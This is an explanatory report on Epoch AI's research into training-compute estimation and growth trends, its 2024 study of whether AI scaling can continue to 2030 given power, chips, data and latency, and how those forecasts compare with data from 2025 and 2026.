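# Epoch AI's research on compute trends and the limits of AI scaling

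## How Epoch AI estimates training compute, and how fast it has grown

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that estimates how much computation, data, hardware and money go into artificial intelligence and forecasts how far each can grow. Its main product is a public database of AI models, which by November 2026 covered over 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. The database gives each model's size, data and training computation where staff could find or estimate them. According to Epoch AI, the Stanford AI Index and the British government cite its work. Much public argument about the pace of AI starts from its numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has provided much of the institute's funding. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, one of the institute's tests of mathematical ability.

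A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it text split into tokens of about 0.8 of an English word each, having it predict each next token, and adjusting the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. This total excludes experiments, failed runs and later use by customers. Researchers write these large totals in shorthand, so 4e25 means a 4 followed by 25 zeros.

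Developers had reason to expect that more compute would give better models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. A company could therefore forecast roughly how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for it. Two years later a team at DeepMind worked out how to divide compute between model size and training data. Their Chinchilla rule, named after the model they trained to test it, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer with 100 times the compute should then build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to growth in scale.

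### Two ways to count

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's guide to its methods, describes two main routes. One counts the operations. Each token that passes through the model costs about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six:

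training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains on the same text more than once, Epoch counts each pass. For a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Epoch counts only the active parameters.

The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another, so large runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

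Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows both at work, because Meta disclosed so much about it. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6e25 FLOP

Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, at about 40% utilisation. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second:

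16,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 6.2 million ≈ 3.9e25 FLOP

Both round to 4e25. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, since a developer normally works out its utilisation by counting operations in the first place. It does show that the reported chips, days and tokens fit together. (Meta used 37 tokens per parameter, nearly twice what the Chinchilla rule advises. Such overtraining yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run.)

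OpenAI said only that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch's staff assumed a number format, which determines the chip's peak speed, and a utilisation of 30%, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP. They prefer to count operations when they can, because estimates based on chip time often need such guesses.

When a developer discloses neither set of inputs, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, the staff fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. They combine these results with other information, such as how many chips the company owns. For leading models of 2024, they fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. A company with better training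 methods reaches the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to less efficient models would overestimate the compute it used.

Epoch grades each compute estimate by its uncertainty. "Confident" means Epoch is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. The GPT-4 estimate of 2e25 FLOP is Speculative because it is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, that grade gives a range from under 1e24 to over 6e26 FLOP.

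### The measured trend

The database began as the dataset for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in February 2022. They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, in line with the progress of computer chips. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then shortened the doubling time to about six months. They also found a separate class of much larger models starting in late 2015, most of them from big companies. Training compute for their 98 models from 2010 to 2022 grew 4.4x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8x to 5.3x. For the large-scale class, it grew only 2.3x a year between 2016 and 2022 (1.6x to 3.0x).

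In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 models. It plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, fitted a straight line, and converted the slope into a yearly multiple. It then refitted the line on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to get an uncertainty interval. Compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). A model counts as notable if it has a record benchmark result, over 1,000 citations, wide use or historical importance. In the two years of data since the first paper, the estimated growth was 4.4x a year, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x was too wide to show whether the pace had changed.

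Notable models include many small ones, but forecasters mostly care about the largest, and the estimated growth rate for those depends on how they are defined. The 2022 paper identified large models by how far their training compute exceeded the average at the time. In 2024 Epoch adopted a simpler definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year and the new one 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). Any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.2x and 5.4x, so the database's later change from the top ten to the top five should make little difference to the estimate.

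A single growth rate for the whole period also hides a slowdown at the frontier around 2018. Epoch AI estimates the later rate, which is the relevant one for forecasts, at 4.2x a year, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The slowdown could have begun anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019, and its cause is uncertain. Growth may have been faster at first because early researchers were using far less hardware than they could have, then slowed once training runs reached about 1e22 FLOP and further growth needed large dedicated clusters.

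Two models complicate the picture: AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2017. They spent most of their compute simulating games, and they sit so far above everything else of their time that they steepen the line before them and flatten it afterwards. Epoch leaves them out of its headline figure. Another choice is whether the line may only bend at the break or may also jump to a new level. The four combinations give these growth rates for the years after the break:

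| Shape of the fitted line | AlphaGo models included | AlphaGo models excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bend only | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Bend and jump | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Epoch uses a statistical score to choose between fits. The fit with a jump scores best when the AlphaGo models are included, but the fit with only a bend scores slightly better when they are excluded. The lowest figure, 3.3x, therefore comes from a fit that did not score best. A fair reading of the table is 4x to 5x, which is also the range Epoch recommends, though it calls its interpretation uncertain.

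Training compute for language models as a group grew even faster, at 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024. The original version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, took about 7e18 FLOP to train in 2017, and Llama 3.1 took five million times as much seven years later. But much of this growth came from language models catching up with other kinds of AI. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3.

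As a check, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and compared the result with its estimates for two later giants:

| | Projection at 4x a year | Projection at 5x a year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5e25 |

The fit is good, but this is a weak test because the growth rates come from data that already include both models, and Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative". Epoch also calculated what a forecaster could have predicted using only data up to GPT-3. Compute was growing 3.2x a year among notable models and 6.9x among frontier models, which would put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence that the method predicts well.

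Compute that grows 5x a year ends up about twice as large after three years as compute that grows 4x a year, and nearly four times as large after six, having grown about 15,600-fold rather than 4,100-fold. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP, six years of growth at 4x a year leads to 2e29 FLOP, the size of training run that Epoch's 2024 report on scaling considered for 2030. Growth at 5x a year leads to 8e29 FLOP.

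### Chips, time and money

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and Epoch AI measured the growth of each for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year (80% interval 1.50x to 1.91x), the length of a run 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) and the speed of a chip 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x). Larger clusters, longer runs and faster chips account for roughly 40%, a third and a quarter of the growth, respectively. Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x from fitting compute directly, because many entries are missing at least one of these figures. Utilisation also improved slightly, perhaps 1.1x a year, though this estimate is based on only 22 models.

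Of these, only run length plainly cannot keep growing at its current rate. Six more years of growth at 1.53x per year would lengthen Llama's 72-day training run to two and a half years, by which time the chips and methods would be out of date.

Spending on training has grown more slowly than compute because each FLOP keeps getting cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the cost of training 45 frontier models from hardware depreciation and electricity. The cost of a run rose 2.4x a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the chips and servers used would have cost about $800 million. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubles the estimates but gives nearly the same growth, 2.6x a year. Any single estimate may be off by a factor of three or more. If the trend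 continues, the largest run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### How well the estimates hold up

The later figures are similar to those from 2024. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4x a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5x a year since 2020, with a narrower interval than before, 4x to 6x. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

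xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and by then the trend from Gemini Ultra called for 4e26 to 6e26, so it landed on the line. But the page that names it also lists survey data from July 2026. A year at 4x to 5x should have produced a run of 2e27 or more, and the database had none to show. Either the largest runs stopped growing at the old pace or companies stopped revealing enough for anyone to tell.

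By 2025 there were signs that newer models do not always take more compute to train. That September, Epoch's analysts argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months before GPT-5. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers. According to the analysts, extra compute by 2025 improved models more at this stage than in pretraining. With rivals close behind, OpenAI lacked the time and the problems to train on that it would have needed to scale up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied the method heavily to a smaller model.

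Scores that Anthropic later published fit this account, at least for GPT-4.5 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of the same period. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text after pretraining. Yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

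A more direct test came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 1e26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. On Epoch's trend, the largest run of December 2026 should be 3e27 FLOP or more, at least 30 times the upper limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so omitting that stage does not explain the gap.

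In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that exceeded 1e26 FLOP. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's earlier guess of around 1e27 FLOP for Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, could therefore still be right. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, noted that this was about what Epoch's trend implied. Nesov did revise his figure for the mid-sized Opus 4 models. He had assumed 3e26 FLOP and a cluster of about 50,000 H100s, and now thinks a cluster half that size is more likely.

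This weakens the assumption that the most capable models come from the largest training runs, but it doesn't refute a trend that follows the largest runs, whoever makes them. Anthropic had hinted as much before. Willison (2025) recorded the company saying in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though it expected later models to be much bigger.

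Estimates of a model's training compute based on its developer's chip supply are most likely to be wrong when final training runs use little of that supply, and they use less than Epoch's researchers once thought. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the later one covers a whole company's research and measures spending rather than compute, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. But the share was also small at two much smaller Chinese companies that published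 accounts when they went public, at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure relies on a very rough estimate for one video model.

Anthropic's accounts show an even larger gap between the cost of a training run and total compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 40% utilisation and the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs between $105 million and $210 million, or one to two days of that spending. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but plenty remains for research that Epoch's definition of training compute excludes.

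Overestimates distort the growth rate less than the figure for any one model. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate would not change. But the measured growth rate would be too high if the error has grown as companies have become more secretive and more efficient. For example, if the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2026 were three times too high, measured growth of 5x a year would really be 4.2x.

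## The 2024 report on scaling to 2030: power, chips and latency

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examines whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year through 2030. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from about 5e25 FLOP in 2024 to about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 (2019).

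The researchers considered four possible obstacles: electric power, chips, training data, and unavoidable delays in the training process, which they called the latency wall. They estimated the largest training run each would allow in 2030 and took the smallest estimate as their answer. Most of the inputs were guesses informed by industry figures, so they gave each one a range and ran simulations that drew values from it. They also linked related inputs, so that a simulation with fast growth in chip production, for example, usually had fast growth in power supply too. Their published ranges are 80% intervals.

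The study examined what companies could do, and mostly left aside whether they would want to pay around $200 billion for the hardware for a 2e29 FLOP training run. If the largest run of 2030 is much smaller, that alone won't show that the researchers were wrong.

### Power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but it should not need 5,000 times the power. Chips were becoming about 1.28x more energy-efficient each year, which makes roughly 4x by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely, doubles the FLOP from the same power. The researchers also expected runs to get 20% longer each year, or 3x by 2030, which spreads the work over more time. Together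 these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

That is about 200 times Llama's power, and Epoch rounds it to 6 gigawatts (GW). For comparison, a large aluminium smelter draws about 1 GW, and all US data centres together averaged a little over 20 GW.

The assumption that runs will lengthen from Llama's 72 days to seven months looks the weakest of the three. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs stay at 72 days, the same calculation gives 17 GW.

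The researchers estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW, which is short of 6 GW but enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, close to the low end of that range. Journalists had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a site of up to 5 GW, but the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, thought a site that size would be hard to find. Even a 5 GW campus would need a run of more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP.

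A company can get more power by splitting a training run across several sites. The United States had about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024, and 15% growth a year would bring it to 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. The researchers gave a third of this to the best-supplied company and assumed that it could put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to 8 GW, not far above the 6 GW needed. Allowing for uncertainty in each step gives a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for a run of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

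A run can be split this way because the model adjusts its parameters only after processing a large batch of tokens. Different sites can each handle part of a batch and need to exchange results only once per batch. To test whether distance matters, the researchers imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining the main American data-centre regions. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange takes two trips, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that allows a run of 6e31 FLOP, so the distance between sites is not the limiting constraint.

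Bandwidth, the amount of data the links can carry per second, is a tighter limit. With just one of the best network switches of 2024, sharing the updates to a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds per batch and cap the run at 3e28 FLOP. But a company can use many switches in parallel, and switches were getting about 1.5x faster each year, so the researchers expected links good enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by 2030. Extra fibre is also cheap on this scale, since a 6,000 km cable across the Atlantic cost only $165 million. The calculation seems sound, but a year later the longest separation that EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) listed as demonstrated was 50 miles.

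Developers could also pay for new power stations. By 2030, the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips, an expense that a company already spending hundreds of billions of dollars could probably afford. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten, and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. The researchers therefore assumed that no more power would be available than utilities and analysts already forecast.

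### Chips

An H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation over six months, or 15.8 million seconds, a run of 2e29 FLOP needs:

2e29 / (2e15 × 0.40 × 15.8 million) ≈ 16 million H100s

Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Chips in 2030 will be newer and faster, so Epoch counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

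TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The main shortages were in memory and packaging rather than in the processors themselves, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. An AI processor needs a constant flow of data from memory, so manufacturers stack memory chips into fast blocks, called high-bandwidth memory, and mount them next to the processor in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. New packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026.

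TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts of growth in high-bandwidth memory ranged from 45% to 60% a year. The researchers assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, the range of recent expansions in packaging, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year.

The researchers estimated that the leading lab would have 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, and again assumed that it would use 80% of them for training. The 80% comes from a rough argument: if serving a model takes as much compute as training it did, and training compute quadruples every year, then serving last year's model takes about a quarter of this year's supply and leaves the rest for training. In the median simulation, a lab could use 100 million H100-equivalents in one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

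### The latency wall

More chips speed up training only where they can work at the same time, but some steps have to happen in order. Each layer of a language model needs the output of the one before. For every batch, the computation runs forward through all the layers to make predictions, then backward through them to work out how to adjust the parameters. The next batch can't start until that is done.

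A developer can get through the data in fewer steps by using larger batches, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens barely improve each update to the model. Larger models are trained on more data, so they need more batches, and they usually also have more layers.

The researchers estimated the shortest possible time per layer. Each layer takes four matrix multiplications in a row on the way forward and, in their simplified count, four more on the way back. Starting one takes a chip about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and sharing the result among the chips of one server takes about 9.2 more:

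8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds per layer

They rounded this up to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured batch size for GPT-4. With those figures, the largest model a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. By their rule for how depth grows with size, it would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would need about 230 million batches, which would take the full nine months and use 6e31 FLOP.

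A cluster big enough for this would spread each layer over many servers, and messages between servers are slower than messages within one. For 300 million H100s, the researchers estimated 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. But larger models may be able to use larger batches, which could raise the limit by a factor of ten. Their final range was 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Even the low end is 15 times the size of the training run the trend projects for 2030.

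### The combined answer

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Considering all the constraints together, the researchers concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. This is uncertain because the ranges for power, chips and data all start below 2e29 FLOP. If any one of the three is near the low end of its range, 4x annual growth in training compute will end before 2030.

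### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

Epoch returned to the power question in August 2025 with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI put the largest runs of the day at 100 to 150 MW. Epoch AI forecast that the power for the largest run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The faster rate follows from growth of 4.2x a year in training compute, with slow gains in chip efficiency (1.33x) and run length (1.10x):

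4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is in the lower part of the new range. The study is weaker evidence that anyone can supply that much power, because its authors did not model the bottlenecks in detail. They thought US AI data centres could have more than 50 GW in 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 calculation. If one training run could still use about 26% of the total, it would get 13 GW.

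Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The largest operating site in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceX, now xAI's parent company. Epoch's ranking that month put it at about 946 MW of IT power, excluding cooling. With cooling, it would draw about 1.1 GW, a little under a fifth of the 6 GW needed in 2030.

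Epoch's figures put Colossus 2's computing capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site on the list, should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. This implies that the capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months, which is slower than the recent pace. At that rate, a single site would still pass 16 million by late 2029, enough for a six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP.

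The hardware already exists for a training run that keeps up with the trend. A three-month run on all of Colossus 2, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, would use about 7e27 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest run in December 2026 at about 1e27 FLOP, starting from 5e25 in August 2024, when the study appeared, or about 3e27, starting from Gemini Ultra eight months earlier. Several companies share Colossus 2, so none of them may be able to use all of it at once. Even so, if the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, a lack of large sites is probably not the reason.

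Chip supply has also grown about as fast as the researchers assumed. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The 2024 study contains no directly comparable figure, but its assumptions about production and chip speed imply one:

1.30 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 and 2.00 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9

The measured 2.5x falls in the upper half of that range. If chips did get 44% faster each year, production must have grown about 74% a year. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

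### Growing faster than the chip supply

Training compute can grow 4x a year for a while, even though the chip supply grows only 2.5x a year, because one training run uses so little of the total. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was going on. The 2024 study allowed for about 26%. At these growth rates, a run's share grows 1.6x a year and takes about five years to get from 2.5% to 26%, just long enough to reach 2030 if we start in 2025. If training compute grew 5x a year, the share would reach 26% in a little over three years.

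The leading labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably had under half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the total and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

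After that, their growth could be no faster than the world's. To keep it at 4x a year, according to Epoch AI, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI concluded that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A slowdown could come sooner if each expansion takes longer to build than the last. Epoch AI made this argument in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter for its staff's more opinionated pieces. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they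 pay for one step and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Growth therefore slows as the waits get longer. If the 2025 trend continued, a lab would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the best guess in the article was that longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

The argument concerns a lab's whole stock of compute. It allows for training runs that could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock. It also cites xAI's first Colossus, which was built in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Spending shows no sign of slowing so far. The projection started from growth of 2.2x a year at OpenAI, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. The argument won't be properly tested until labs depend on new chip factories.

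*AI in 2030* is more optimistic. It found no clear obstacle to training compute growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030, when the largest run would take about 1e29 FLOP and 10 GW. Epoch AI listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the cluster in *AI in 2030* costs about $200 billion and the delays in the newsletter's argument are longest near $1 trillion.

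Neither forecast gives much weight to the possibility that customers will want the chips more than training teams do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4x. The demand figure is rough because it relies on token counts from Google and an industry-wide estimate, with no information on the size of the models involved. But prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. Epoch AI reported in May that an hour of chip time had become about 30% more expensive that year.

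This casts doubt on the assumption that a lab can use 80% of its chips for one run. In figures Epoch AI collected for *AI in 2030*, serving models took 60% to 80% of compute. Final training runs get only part of the rest, since Denain and Wu found that they account for a minority of research spending on compute. These yearly averages don't refute the 80% assumption, which is about what a lab could do for a few months, but a lab that did this would have to turn away paying customers. If the largest run continued to use only 2.5% of the world's chips, the median chip limit would fall from 9e29 FLOP to about 9e28, less than half of what the trend requires.

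### Whether investors will pay

The 2024 study suggested that investors might be persuaded to fund runs of this size if, for example, a new model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Companies rarely publish revenue by model, so this can't be checked directly, but company-wide revenue has reached that scale. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was near $45 billion by May. At that rate, the company takes in $20 billion in less than six months.

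Investors have responded by spending on chips and data centres, at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The companies doing most of the building may soon have to draw on savings or raise outside money to pay for it. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

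## Will human-written text run out?

The data limit in the 2030 report builds on earlier work at Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the data stock, the total amount of text in a given source. The largest training sets of 2022 held about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year. The researchers expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

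To estimate the stock of high-quality text, Epoch looked at what developers had put into three well-known training sets. About half was web text, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. Epoch estimated how much text existed in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality training set. That gave a total stock of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

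Training sets reached that size on schedule. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. But developers didn't run out of text, because far more of it was usable than the researchers had thought. In 2024 the researchers published a revision, which estimated that developers would use all public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

Epoch AI attributes the change to two findings from 2023. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train models as well as, or better than, curated sources such as books. Because the web is much larger than those sources, this raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. Applied to roughly 10 trillion tokens, the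 two corrections give 100 to 250 trillion, fairly close to the 300 trillion in Epoch's summary of the new paper.

### Counting the web

The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index. The researchers took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and checked how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was in fact the median of their estimates, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. A typical page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

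250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. A wide interval is justified because Google's search interface for programmers, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary web page. Estimates of English's share of the web also differ, with some at 20% and others at 45%, and using the lower figure instead of the higher would make the paper's estimate 2.25 times as large.

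Much of this text is spam, duplication or gibberish. The researchers assumed that developers would keep 10% to 40% of it, and that repeated training would make the remainder worth 3 to 5 times as much. The result is the effective stock. With 20% kept and a gain of 4, the two adjustments nearly cancel:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The paper's projection also shows about 400 trillion. Epoch's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, so the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

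### When one training run would use it all

For demand, the researchers averaged two projections. One continues the past growth of training sets, 2.4x a year. The other starts from expected training compute, C, and works out the number of tokens, D, for a model with D/20 parameters, as the Chinchilla rule advises:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6)

A training set of 400 trillion tokens therefore corresponds to a training run of 6 × (4e14)² / 20 ≈ 5e28 FLOP. The 300 trillion tokens in Epoch's summary would support only about 3e28 FLOP.

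Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the web's stock of usable text is about 27 times larger, at 400 trillion. If training datasets keep growing 2.4x a year, they will reach that size in 3.7 years, around the start of 2028. At that rate, ten times as much usable text would delay the date by only 2.6 years.

Overtraining appeals to developers who expect many customers, but it makes human-written text run out sooner. At five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, the same training compute requires √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much data. Training sets grow by about that factor each year.

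| Tokens per parameter, relative to the Chinchilla rule | Data needed for the same compute | Year one run uses the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 2028 |
| 5x | 2.2x | 2027 |
| 100x | 10x | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues considered 5x overtraining reasonable. They modelled a developer who divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving customers to maximize profit. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from about 1x to 100x, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Meta overtrained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by nearly 100x and the 70-billion-parameter one by 11x, but trained its largest, Llama 3.1 405B, at less than twice the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining a model near the limit of a company's compute is expensive, so the 2025 date was never likely for the largest models.

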